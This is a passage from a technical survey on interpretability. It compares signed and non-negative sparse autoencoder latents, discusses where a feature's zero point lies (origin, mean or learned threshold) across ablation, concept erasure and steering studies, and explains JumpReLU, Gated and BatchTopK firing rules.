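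Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. For example, two of these hypotheses could differ on whether r and −r count as the same.

### Signed coefficients in sparse coding

Sparse autoencoders descend from *sparse coding*, which allowed negative values. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) traces the approach to the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who published a method for learning a sparse code for natural images in 1996. The classical objective, as given in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, is to minimise

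½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over the data. The columns of D are directions of length 1, z holds their coefficients, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and λ sets how heavily they count. A coefficient of −0.5 costs as much as one of 0.5. If a direction represents an edge that is light on the left and dark on the right, a negative coefficient gives the same edge with light and dark exchanged, so one direction serves for both.

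The two ends of these axes are also interchangeable. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore counts two trained dictionaries as equivalent if their directions differ only in order and sign.

One-sided features come from an additional constraint, z ≥ 0, which reflects the idea that components should contribute in one direction only. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, calls this constraint a "common but non-essential choice". The history shows that sparsity and one-sidedness are separate assumptions, since a feature can be zero on nearly every token and still take both signs on the few where it is active. Neither this history nor the success of non-negative methods shows whether language models use axes or rays.

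### AbsTopK

In *AbsTopK*, posted in October 2025, Xudong Zhu, Mohammad Mahdi Khalili and Zhihui Zhu proposed a sparse autoencoder with signed latents. They argue that the usual kind splits a single axis into two latents. Suppose a network adds 1.5h to its activations for "man" and −1.5h for "woman", where h is a direction. A nonnegative latent whose decoder direction is h can reproduce the first but not the second. Without another latent that points along −h, the autoencoder loses one side of the contrast. With two latents, a researcher has to notice that they belong together before treating them as one concept.

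The argument is sound for any quantity that is signed. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies the same reasoning to networks that solve equations from physics, where some fields are known to take positive and negative values. A single non-negative latent can't follow such a field, so *PhysSAE* looks for a pair, one for each sign, and measures how much more of the field's variation the pair explains than one latent does. Language has no such equation to show which quantities are signed, and a pair of opposite latents need not come from a single axis.

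AbsTopK changes only the rule for which latents fire. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest pre-activations, sets the rest to zero and allows no negative values. AbsTopK keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values and leaves their signs alone. Zhu and his co-authors derive both rules from sparsity penalties, with AbsTopK as the version without the constraint z ≥ 0. For four latents and k = 2, the rules give:

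| Latent | Pre-activation | TopK | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | −3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| D | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

TopK discards latent B, even though its response is the strongest of the four. To keep that response, a TopK autoencoder would need another latent with the opposite encoder direction, whose pre-activation would be 3.0. AbsTopK keeps B and drops C.

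Latents C and D have opposite signs, but AbsTopK sets both to zero because two other latents are further from zero. A zero therefore doesn't mark the midpoint of a contrast. The boundary where a latent's sign changes is also learned, and it passes through the origin only if the latent's encoder bias is zero.

In the main example in *AbsTopK*, Zhu and his co-authors wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "man" or "woman" at a flower stall, and found a latent that was positive on "man" and negative on "woman". The slides for their ICLR presentation identify it as latent 15741 and show this pattern in three such pairs. If training had started from different random numbers, "woman" could as easily have been the positive end. The example shows that one signed latent can separate two opposed words. It is weaker evidence of an axis for sex in general, which would also have to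 separate "king" from "queen" and "he" from "she".

### Tests on language models

Zhu and his co-authors trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on two layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. JumpReLU keeps every pre-activation above a threshold. Each autoencoder had 16 times as many latents as input dimensions. For TopK and AbsTopK, k was about a tenth of the number of input dimensions, from 51 for Pythia to 256 for Qwen.

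They varied the number of active latents and measured the squared reconstruction error relative to the squared length of the activation vector. At most levels of sparsity, AbsTopK had the lowest error of the three. When they replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions, AbsTopK also best preserved the model's ability to predict text.

Five further tests checked how well the latents matched known concepts:

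- **Sparse probing** trains a classifier on a few latents to recognise things like a person's profession or a programming language.
- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse profession with gender, sets selected latents to zero, and measures how much of the confusion disappears.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** sets the latents for one class to zero and checks that the probe for that class suffers while the others don't.
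- **RAVEL** changes one attribute of a thing, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that the others stay the same.
- **Absorption** tests whether a latent for a general property, such as a word's first letter, stays silent on some words because a more specific latent has taken over. The score is reversed so that higher is better.

The table averages the published scores over the eight layers.

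| Test | TopK | JumpReLU | AbsTopK | Layers where AbsTopK scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 6 of 8 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 8 of 8 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 8 of 8 |
| RAVEL | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 6 of 8 |
| Absorption | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 6 of 8, with one tie |

The advantage is a point or two on three of the tests and larger on the two that set latents to zero. A plausible reason for the larger advantage is that zeroing a signed latent removes both ends of a contrast, while zeroing one latent of an opposite pair leaves the other in place.

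Nelson and colleagues got different results when they trained both kinds of autoencoder themselves, with 4,096 latents and k = 40. AbsTopK had higher reconstruction error than TopK on both Pythia-160M (0.177 against 0.166) and the vision model DINOv2 (0.235 against 0.217). It also did worse on the two tests that set latents to zero, scoring 0.330 against 0.381 on spurious correlations and 0.031 against 0.043 on targeted perturbation. They suggest that the reconstruction results might conflict because of differences in training. For the spurious-correlation test, they suspect that zeroing favours TopK, because a zero in TopK clearly means "absent". This is nearly the opposite of the explanation that fits the earlier scores, so neither explanation deserves much confidence.

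AbsTopK had one consistent advantage in the experiments. Two training runs from different starting points produced more similar sets of directions with AbsTopK than with TopK. The average absolute cosine between the two sets was 0.87 for AbsTopK and 0.81 for TopK on Pythia, and 0.86 and 0.84 on DINOv2.

They also generated artificial vectors as sums of 4,096 random directions with coefficients of either sign, so every feature was an axis. On this data, AbsTopK had a much lower error (0.318 against 0.447), and its directions were far more stable (a cosine of 0.94 against 0.61). If most features in Pythia-160M were axes, one might expect at least some of that gain in reconstruction to appear there, but it didn't. This is only mild evidence against axes, since real activations differ from the artificial ones in many other ways.

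### The extra capacity of signed latents

Where AbsTopK does reconstruct better than TopK at equal k, it has the advantage of also choosing a sign for each active latent. Each set of k active latents therefore allows 2ᵏ sign combinations in AbsTopK and only one in TopK. Nelson and colleagues describe this as doubling the dictionary's capacity with the same number of parameters. A TopK autoencoder would need twice as many latents, arranged in opposite pairs, to have the same directions available.

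The extra capacity is useful whether or not the two ends of a line have opposite meanings. If a language model stores two unrelated features on one line, as the toy model of superposition does, AbsTopK can represent both with a single latent, positive for one and negative for the other. This saves as much capacity and reduces reconstruction error as much as merging "man" and "woman" would. A lower error is therefore evidence that many lines are used on both sides, but not that the two sides have opposite meanings.

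*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* calculates that if a fraction p of the features come in opposite pairs, a signed autoencoder needs only 1 − p/2 times as many latents as a non-negative one, or 10% fewer when p = 0.2. The paper also compares a signed autoencoder with 16,384 latents to a non-negative one with 32,768, which is fairer than comparing them at equal size. Across three locations in each of two language models, with 64 latents active on average, the signed autoencoder's R² was between 0.008 lower and 0.022 higher than the non-negative one's.

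That is weaker support for two-sided lines than it looks, because in every case at least 35% of the larger autoencoder's 32,768 latents never fired. The share of signed latents with enough activity on both sides to calibrate each side separately varied from 4% to 77%, depending on the model, the location and the autoencoder's size. According to the paper, unrelated features packed into one latent can inflate this share. In its blinded audit, a latent's two sides rarely formed an opposition that could be named.

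## The view that zero lies at a reference point, not at the origin

Calling one side of an axis negative presupposes a zero between the two sides. The reference-point view places that zero at some meaningful activation and measures a feature's value as displacement from it. On this view the origin, though the simplest choice, is only the point where the coordinates happen to be zero. The Celsius scale also measures from a reference point, the freezing point of water. On that scale, 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, and −5 degrees is not an absence of heat, but a difference of 10 degrees means the same anywhere.

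### Linear and affine features

The value of a linear feature is the projection r·x, so it doubles when the activation vector doubles. An affine feature adds a constant k to the projection. If k = −3 and the projection is 4, the value is 1, and doubling the activation vector raises it to 5, not 2.

The choice would matter little if activations were centred on the origin, but in trained language models they usually aren't. The training objective depends only on the model's predictions, and a constant offset in the activations need not affect these. Suppose a layer computes Wx + b and every x shifts by the same vector δ. Changing the bias to b − Wδ restores the old output:

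W(x + δ) + (b − Wδ) = Wx + b

Small averages also add up over many coordinates. If each of 4,096 coordinates averages 0.1, the mean activation vector lies 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4 from the origin. The residual stream accumulates the average output of every earlier layer, so its activation vectors tend to share a large common component that carries no information about the particular token.

Most transformers do give the origin one special role. They rescale each activation vector to a standard size before passing it to the next layer. This rescaling is relative to the origin, so shifting every vector by the same amount would change its effect. But this does not make the origin a neutral state, and ordinary text doesn't produce an activation vector of all zeros.

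### What changes when every activation shifts

Suppose the average activation vector is (1, 0) for examples with a concept and (−1, 0) for examples without it. Adding δ = (2, 4) to every activation vector moves the averages to (3, 4) and (1, 4).

| Quantity | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Probe scores, with the bias refitted | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
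| Cosine similarity of the two averages | −1 | 0.92 |
| Change from doubling the first average | (1, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Change from setting the first coordinate to zero | −1 and +1 | −3 and −1 |

A shift doesn't change the difference in means. The probe in the example has weights w = (1, 0), and its bias changes from 0 to −2. With the old bias, the two averages would score 3 and 1, and the probe would assign both to the class with the concept. In general, a bias of b − w·δ gives every shifted vector its old score, so the boundary moves with the data.

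Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors measured from the origin, so it changes when the origin moves. Two averages that pointed in exactly opposite directions can point in nearly the same direction after the move. A negative cosine between activation vectors is therefore weak evidence that they are opposites, unless there is a reason to measure from that origin. Cosines between differences, such as queen minus king and woman minus man, don't change when the origin moves.

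Olah's rule is that a network represents a feature more strongly by lengthening its vector. This rule concerns the feature's own contribution to the activation, because doubling a shifted vector doubles the shift too. Separating that contribution from the rest of the activation requires a reference point.

The last row of the table shows the usual way to delete a feature. Before the shift, it moves both averages to the midpoint between them. After the shift, it moves both to (0, 4), which is outside their original range, one unit beyond the average without the concept. The difference between the averages disappears in both cases. If the deletion measures from the mean of the two averages instead, it moves both to their midpoint with or without the shift, because the mean also shifts by δ.

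### Candidates for zero

The overall mean and the mean of examples without the concept can be close together or far apart, depending on how common the concept is. Let a fraction π of the examples have the concept, and let r = μ₊ − μ₋ be the difference in means. The overall mean is then

μ = πμ₊ + (1 − π)μ₋ = μ₋ + πr

If the reference point in the general formula is μ, examples without the concept have an average value of −π, and examples with it have an average value of 1 − π.

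| Reference point | Average value without the concept | Average value with it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin, before the shift above | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Origin, after the shift | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Overall mean, concept in half the examples | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Overall mean, concept in one example in 1,000 | −0.001 | 0.999 |
| Mean without the concept | 0 | 1 |

The same feature can therefore look like an axis in a balanced dataset and like a ray in ordinary text, where most concepts are rare. Researchers often build balanced datasets to find a direction, so negative values in such a dataset don't show that the network represents an opposite.

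Setting zero at the mean of the examples without the concept gives the same values for any π, but requires choosing those examples. For "contains a dog's head", any photos without dogs will do, although cat photos would give a different mean from photos of bridges. For male⇒female, the examples without "female" could be male words, which would put zero at the male end, or words unrelated to sex, which would put it somewhere else.

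### The decoder bias of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder learns its own reference point, the decoder bias b_d, which is its output when no latent is active. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) identifies this bias with the centring term in the sum of features that the autoencoder is supposed to recover.

The decoder bias is not simply the mean. If the latents' values stay fixed, the b_d that minimises the average squared error is

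b_d = mean of x − (mean of f₁)d₁ − (mean of f₂)d₂ − …

A latent that has the value 5 on 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere averages 0.05, so it moves the bias only 0.05 away from the mean along its decoder direction. A latent with the value 5 on half of all tokens moves it by 2.5. The bias can thus serve as a "nothing active" state even when some latents fire often. The sparsity penalty helps to place it there, since moving the bias away from the commonest state would force some latent to be active on most tokens to compensate. (For a quantity that varies on every token and that two opposite latents share, the penalty favours the median.)

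Early sparse autoencoders also subtracted b_d from the input, so detection and reconstruction started from the same point, and each encoder direction acted only on the part of the activation that the latents had to reconstruct. Without the subtraction, the encoder's dot product includes the constant eᵢ·b_d. If that constant is 20 and the feature adds between 0 and 5, the dot product ranges from 20 to 25, and the encoder bias must be trained to cancel the 20 before the latent can switch off. The starting value of b_d mattered for the same reason. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) followed Bricken and colleagues in starting b_d at the geometric median of a sample of activations, the point with the smallest total distance to them.

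In April 2024 Anthropic published a recipe that dropped the subtraction and started both biases at zero. It multiplied the activations by a constant to standardise their average length but did not centre them. The team wanted to lower the training loss. The recipe is not evidence that the subtraction did harm, because the team had not tested every change separately and thought the most important one was letting decoder directions have any length. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same form of encoder. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead fixes a reference point before training starts by subtracting the mean of the training activations.

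In principle, these recipes can all find the same latents. *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (2016) notes that if an autoencoder can recover a sparse code from data with no constant offset, it can also recover the code after a constant vector is added to all the data, and vice versa. In practice, training might still find one version more easily than the other.

The reference point also affects how good a reconstruction looks. If the average squared error is 1, the variance around the mean is 10, and the mean lies 10 from the origin, then the average squared length is 110. The error is 10% of the variance but under 1% of the squared length. *AbsTopK* divides by the squared length and the aircraft study uses explained variance, so their figures aren't comparable, although both measures rank autoencoders on the same activations in the same order.

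### The undetermined origin of the output embeddings

The zero of a language model's output word vectors is a matter of choice, because adding the same vector δ to all of them leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The probability of a word y is proportional to exp(c·u(y)), where c is the context vector and u(y) is the word's vector, or output embedding. The shift multiplies each of these terms by exp(c·δ), and this factor cancels when the softmax function divides each term by their sum to make the probabilities add up to 1. If two words have scores c·u(y) of 2 and 1 and the shift adds 5 to both, the odds between them are still e to 1.

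We therefore cannot tell from the model's behaviour where the zero of its output embeddings lies. This argument doesn't extend to the context vector c. Adding δ to c changes the score of each word by δ·u(y), which differs between words, so the predictions change. At c = 0, every word in the vocabulary is equally likely. This state is well defined but strange to call neutral, since "the" would be no more likely than the rarest word.

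In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues needed an origin because they wanted to represent a feature such as "is an animal" as a vector with a length, and not only a direction. They chose one as follows:

1. Suppose a direction represents "animal" perfectly. Moving the context vector along it makes animal words more likely but doesn't change the odds of "dog" against "cat", or of one non-animal word against another.
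2. The odds of "dog" against "cat" stay fixed only if both words have the same projection onto the direction. All animal words therefore share one projection, and all other words share another, lower one.
3. Shift the embeddings so that the lower projection is zero. Animal words then have a positive projection, which sets the length of the animal vector.

Each feature fixes one component of the origin, so d features with linearly independent directions determine the origin completely in a d-dimensional space. Each feature then has a ray, on which zero means that the word lacks the attribute.

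Park and colleagues don't expect training to produce such exact representations, and in their experiments they used the average embedding over the vocabulary as the origin. This is a good approximation for rare attributes. By the same calculation as above, if 1% of the vocabulary consists of animal words, the average value of the others is −0.01. They estimated vectors for 593 categories of nouns in the model Gemma-2B from some of the words in each category and projected other words onto them. As predicted, held-out members of a category had projections near 1 and random words had projections near 0. The result for random words is little evidence about zero, because after centring, the projections of the whole vocabulary onto any direction average exactly zero. The result for held-out members is real evidence, and it disappeared when they shuffled the embeddings among the words.

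In later work from the same group, *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) move away from ordinary distances. They argue that the natural geometry of such representations is that of the probability distributions they produce. Shifting all the output embeddings together doesn't change those distributions, so a distance between distributions doesn't depend on where the embeddings' zero is.

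### Zero and mean ablation

Experiments on a model's internals can test candidates for zero more directly. In an *ablation*, researchers replace the output of a component, such as an attention head, and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zeros for its main experiments, but calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model" and reran the experiments with means.

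Later layers learn their weights with a component's usual output in place, including its constant part. Replacing that output with zeros is a natural way to remove the component, since it then adds nothing to the residual stream, but this also removes the constant part and can give later layers inputs unlike any in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zero ablation is more aggressive than mean ablation. With zero ablation, its method had to keep more components to maintain good performance.

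Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a component's output. *Deletion* is the loss of the information the component carried about the input, and *spoofing* is the harm done when the replacement carries false information or conflicts with what other components supply. Any replacement that doesn't depend on the input deletes all of this information, so such replacements differ only in the damage they do through spoofing. Li and Janson used gradient descent to search for the constant that does the least damage, and compared it with the usual choices.

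The main comparison used GPT-2 small and prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as using zeros, 33.0% as much as using the mean, and 17.7% as much as using the component's output on another random prompt. The output from another prompt did more damage than the mean even though the model really produces it, presumably because it carries information about the wrong names.

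Li and Janson also ranked the components by importance and compared each ranking with one from a more careful ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.590 when the replacement was zeros, 0.825 when it was the mean and 0.907 when it was the best constant. The choice of zero point therefore affects the ranking of components as well as how important each one looks. The best constant does the least damage partly by definition, since the search minimised damage on the task. It might encode a useful default guess, so it need not be a state in which the component detects nothing.

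An older paper, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), reports the opposite result for convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. As more and more units were ablated, setting them to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. A likely reason is that units in such networks usually end in a ReLU. For example, a unit might be 0 on 90% of images and 5 on the rest. Setting it to 0 changes nothing on that 90%, while setting it to its mean of 0.5 adds a small false signal to all of them, and these signals add up when hundreds of units are ablated. For such a unit, zero does mean "absent", but there is less reason to expect this of attention heads, which have no ReLU on their output.

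### Erasing and steering

*Concept erasure* edits activation vectors so that no linear classifier can predict a concept from them better than a constant guess. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this happens exactly when every class has the same average activation vector. An affine edit replaces each activation vector x with Px + b. Whether it erases the concept depends only on the matrix P, because b shifts every class equally.

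The reference point comes in when the edit should also change the activations as little as possible. Belrose and colleagues showed that the average squared change is the sum of two parts. One depends only on P and the centred data, and the other is the squared distance by which the edit moves the overall mean. The best b makes the second part zero:

b = μ − Pμ

so the edit removes a component of x − μ, and not of x. In the example with the shifted averages, removing the projection from the origin moves the two averages by 3 and 1, a mean squared change of 5. Removing it from the mean moves each by 1, a mean squared change of 1. The difference of 4 is the square of the 2 units by which the first edit moves the overall mean.

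This is a strong argument for the mean if the goal is a small edit, but it doesn't establish whether the mean represents the absence of the concept in the network. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from the language model BERT's representations of short biographies, the accuracy of a classifier that predicted professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. However, they did not compare LEACE with a version measured from the origin. Marshall and colleagues report that removing a projection measured from the origin made one recurrent model incoherent, and that using a class mean did not.

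Steering by adding a vector needs no zero. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, looked for the smallest affine change that gives activations from one class the same mean as those from another. The answer is to add the difference in means and do nothing else. Their second method also matches how the activations spread around the mean, and this brings the reference point back:

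new x = W(x − source mean) + target mean

In one dimension, suppose the source class has mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and the target class has mean 14 and standard deviation 2, so W is 2. An activation of 11, one standard deviation above the source mean, becomes 16, one standard deviation above the target mean. Doubling 11 from the origin and then adding the difference of 4 between the means would give 26, six standard deviations above the target mean. *MIDSTEER* extends this theory and proves that a standard way of removing unwanted behaviours is a special case of LEACE.

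### Offsets in MAxBench

*MAxBench*, the benchmark by Appapogu and colleagues, tests offsets on concepts with many members: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. A method first finds a set of directions for the concept and an offset b. The test then draws random points s from the region they define and replaces the model's activation h with (1 − α)h + αs while the model answers an unrelated prompt. A language model gives the answers three scores from 0 to 2, for mentioning the concept, reading fluently and following the prompt. A fourth score, also from 0 to 2, measures how many different members of the concept appear, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the four.

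With the same directions, an offset at the concept's mean scored better than one at the origin on all four models tested. To measure how much the directions contributed, Appapogu and colleagues also sampled points around the concept's mean equally in every direction.

| Model | Difference in means, offset at the origin | Points around the concept's mean, no chosen directions | Methods with both an offset and chosen directions |
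|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.04 | 1.39 | 1.54–1.59 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.14 | 0.63 | 1.35–1.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.10 | 0.32 | 1.17–1.23 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.74 | 0.31 | 1.22–1.26 |

The location alone did better than a direction from the origin on the smallest model, but much worse on the other three. The offset therefore matters but cannot replace the directions.

The test also somewhat favors offsets. With b at the origin, the points s form a cloud around zero, and mixing them in shrinks the model's own activation. Some of the offset's advantage may therefore come from keeping activations at a normal distance from the origin. Testing an offset at the mean of ordinary text would help show whether this is so, but Appapogu and colleagues left other offsets to future work. Their offset also marks where the concept is present, so it shows that animals occupy a region away from the origin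 but does not show where the absence of animals lies.

### Whether a mean is less arbitrary than the origin

A mean depends on the dataset used to compute it, so a defender of the origin can reply that the mean is no more natural a zero than the origin. If zero is set at the mean, switching from ordinary text to a balanced dataset can change the value of the average example without a concept from about 0 to −0.5, even though the network and the example stay the same.

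But the origin depends on the choice of coordinates, which is even more arbitrary than the choice of dataset used to compute the mean. Shifting the coordinates and adjusting the biases to match can leave the inputs and outputs of a layer's computation unchanged while changing every value measured from the origin. Values measured from the mean stay the same because the mean shifts with the data. The choice of dataset at least specifies what the activation is being compared with, and researchers can state which dataset they used.

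Li and Janson's results allow a rough test of the reply. If means were as arbitrary as the origin, two different means should disagree with each other about as much as either disagrees with zero. Li and Janson tried the mean over the task's own prompts and the mean over those prompts with the names replaced. The best constant did 33.0% of the damage of the first mean and 31.7% of the damage of the second, with rank correlations of 0.825 and 0.833. The corresponding figures for zero were 11.1% and 0.590, far from those for both means. The test is lenient, since the two sets of prompts differ only in their names, and means over poetry and computer code could be much further apart. The results are also evidence against treating the mean as the true zero, because another constant did about a third of its damage.

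The reply is weak for rare concepts. If a concept appears in one example in 1,000, the overall mean differs from the mean without the concept by a thousandth of the distance between the means with and without it. A different sample of ordinary text will hardly move this zero point along the concept's direction, unless it changes other features that project onto that direction. For common contrasts such as tense or formality, the sign can depend on the dataset. A polite work email is informal relative to the mean of a collection of contracts, but formal relative to the mean of a collection of chat messages.

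## The view that a feature is present once a learned threshold is crossed

A score and a cutoff are enough to decide whether an email is formal. The score doesn't have to be measured from the average contract or the average chat message. The threshold view treats a neural network's features the same way, with a cutoff learned in training. In a sparse autoencoder, the score is a latent's pre-activation. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) uses the usual definition, in which a latent is active if its value is above zero after the firing rule.

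A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a plane. If its encoder direction is e, its bias is b and its threshold is θ, it fires when

e·x + b > θ

As with a linear probe, the boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to the direction e, at a distance of (θ − b)/‖e‖ from the origin. If e has length 1, b = −1 and θ = 2, the surface lies 3 units out along e. Moving parallel to the surface never switches the latent on or off, so the feature counts as present everywhere beyond the surface, not just in a cluster around typical examples.

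With a bias of −3 and a threshold of 0, the latent would fire on the same tokens, but a token 4 units out along e would get the value 1 instead of 3. The firing rules differ in how they set the bias and the threshold, and in whether other latents affect the boundary.

### ReLU latents

Let p be the projection of an activation vector onto a latent's encoder direction, scaled to length 1. A ReLU latent with slope m and bias b has the value max(mp + b, 0). It switches on at t = −b/m, and above that point its value is

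m(p − t)

The number t is both the threshold for firing and the zero from which the latent measures strength.

An appendix to *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* uses a made-up feature, present on half of all tokens, to show the problem with using one threshold both to detect a feature and as the zero point for its strength. On tokens without the feature, interference from other features makes the projection vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. On tokens with it, the projection varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With a threshold of 0, the latent gives the right strength when the feature is present, but it also fires on half of the tokens without the feature. Raising the threshold to 1 reduces that share to 16% and misses only about 2% of the tokens with the feature. But the latent's output is now the projection minus 1, so a projection of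 2 gives an output of 1. Doubling the slope brings the typical output back to 2 but also doubles the variation around it.

| Projection | ReLU, t = 0 | ReLU, t = 1 | ReLU, t = 1, slope 2 | Threshold at 1, zero at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| False alarms | 50% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

The last column removes the distortion by giving the latent separate numbers for the threshold and the zero.

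The appendix presents the example as an untested aid to intuition, and its numbers are not optimal. The threshold that minimizes mistakes in the example would be about 1.2. Real features are much rarer than one token in two, which makes the problem worse. If only a tenth of tokens had the feature, the best threshold would rise to about 1.8, and a ReLU latent with that threshold would output 0.2 for a projection of 2.

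The example may also explain why weak activations of ReLU latents are often unrelated to the concept that strong activations indicate. A low threshold lets some noise through but keeps the strong values nearly correct. The usual training penalty is small for false positives with small values, so training does little to raise the threshold.

### Shrinkage

That penalty, known as the L1 penalty, is proportional to the sum of the latent values, and it causes an error of its own. Suppose a single latent has to reproduce the number 1, with no noise at all. Its loss is the squared error plus λ times its value f:

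(1 − f)² + λf

With λ = 1, the correct answer f = 1 has a loss of 1, but the loss is lowest at f = ½, where it is 0.75. The latent's value is therefore half the true strength, an effect researchers call *shrinkage*.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* measured shrinkage in trained autoencoders with a ratio that is 1 when reconstructions are unbiased and below 1 when they are too small. At layer 20 of the language model Gemma-7B, the ratio was 0.77 for a ReLU autoencoder with about 10 active latents per token. It was 1.00 for a Gated autoencoder, which applies the L1 penalty differently, with about as many active latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* tested for shrinkage by keeping the decoder fixed and searching for the non-negative latent values that gave the best reconstruction. The search raised the values of ReLU latents on average, but not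 those of TopK latents, which are trained without an L1 penalty.

The Gated paper also tried correcting the values after training. It froze the encoder and decoder directions of a trained ReLU autoencoder and learned a new scale and shift for each latent's strength. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the performance gap to the Gated autoencoder remained. The firing rule and its penalty therefore seem to affect which directions training finds, as well as how strongly the latents respond.

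### Gated and JumpReLU latents

A Gated latent makes two calculations from the same activation vector. One is a gate that decides whether the latent fires, and the other gives its strength if it does. In the standard version both use the same encoder direction but have their own scale and bias, so the value is

m(p − d) if p > t, and 0 otherwise

with the zero of measurement d at or below the threshold t. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it doesn't push the reported strengths down. Letting the two calculations use different directions slightly worsened the results.

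*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gets the same kind of latent from a single calculation. A JumpReLU latent has one pre-activation z and a learned threshold θ above zero. Its value is z when z exceeds θ and 0 otherwise. The encoder bias sets the zero of measurement, and θ sets how far beyond that zero the latent starts to fire. A latent with a slope of 1, a bias of 0 and θ = 1 gives the last column of the table above.

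The value of a JumpReLU latent jumps from 0 to θ at the boundary, so it can't represent a barely present feature with a small positive value, as a ReLU latent can. Researchers can create a similar jump in a trained ReLU autoencoder by setting small values to zero, and the Gated paper acknowledges that this might close part of the performance gap. The remaining values would still be too low, because they would still be measured from the latent's original threshold.

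*BiJumpReLU*, from *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026), puts a learned threshold on each side of zero, so a latent is inactive between two parallel planes and active outside them.

### Training a threshold

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. Gradient descent can't train a JumpReLU threshold θ directly, because a slight increase in θ almost never changes the output for a given token. The output changes only when θ passes the token's pre-activation, and then it jumps.

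The loss averaged over all tokens does change smoothly, however. Raising θ a little switches the latent off on the few tokens whose pre-activations lie just above it. On each of these tokens, the reconstruction loses whatever the latent contributed, and the autoencoder saves λ, the fixed penalty for an active latent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that the slope of the average loss with respect to θ is

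(average gain at the threshold − λ) × (density of pre-activations at the threshold)

Training raises the threshold if the latent's firing reduces squared error by less than λ on average, and lowers it if the average reduction is more than λ. The threshold settles where the average reduction equals λ.

The method estimates this slope from the tokens in a batch whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around θ. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the window contains three tokens with gains of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Their average gain of 0.3 is less than the penalty, so the threshold goes up. Tokens outside the window have no direct effect on the threshold. This technique is a *straight-through estimator*, which means the autoencoder computes its output with the real step but replaces the step's slope with a narrow bump when it calculates gradients. Narrowing the window reduces bias in the estimates but makes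 them noisier.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues scaled the activations to a mean squared length of 1 and used 0.001 for both the width of the window and the starting threshold. These settings depend on the data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data with known features, retuned both to 1.0. The penalty on firing directly affects only the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder weights learn from the reconstruction error alone.

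### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK has no stored threshold, because its cutoff for each token is the k-th largest pre-activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this directly controls the number of active latents without changing their values. But it also makes whether a feature counts as present depend on the other latents.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, moved this competition from the token to the batch. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values overall, so some tokens can have more than k active latents and others fewer. With two tokens, three latents and k = 2, the rules give:

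| Token | Pre-activations | Kept by TopK | Kept by BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| B | 1, 0.8, 0.2 | 1, 0.8 | 1 |

Under TopK, a pre-activation of 3 can count as absent on one token while 0.8 counts as present on another. BatchTopK removes this inconsistency within a batch. In one trained autoencoder, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. The marker that opens a text, which carries little information, had the fewest.

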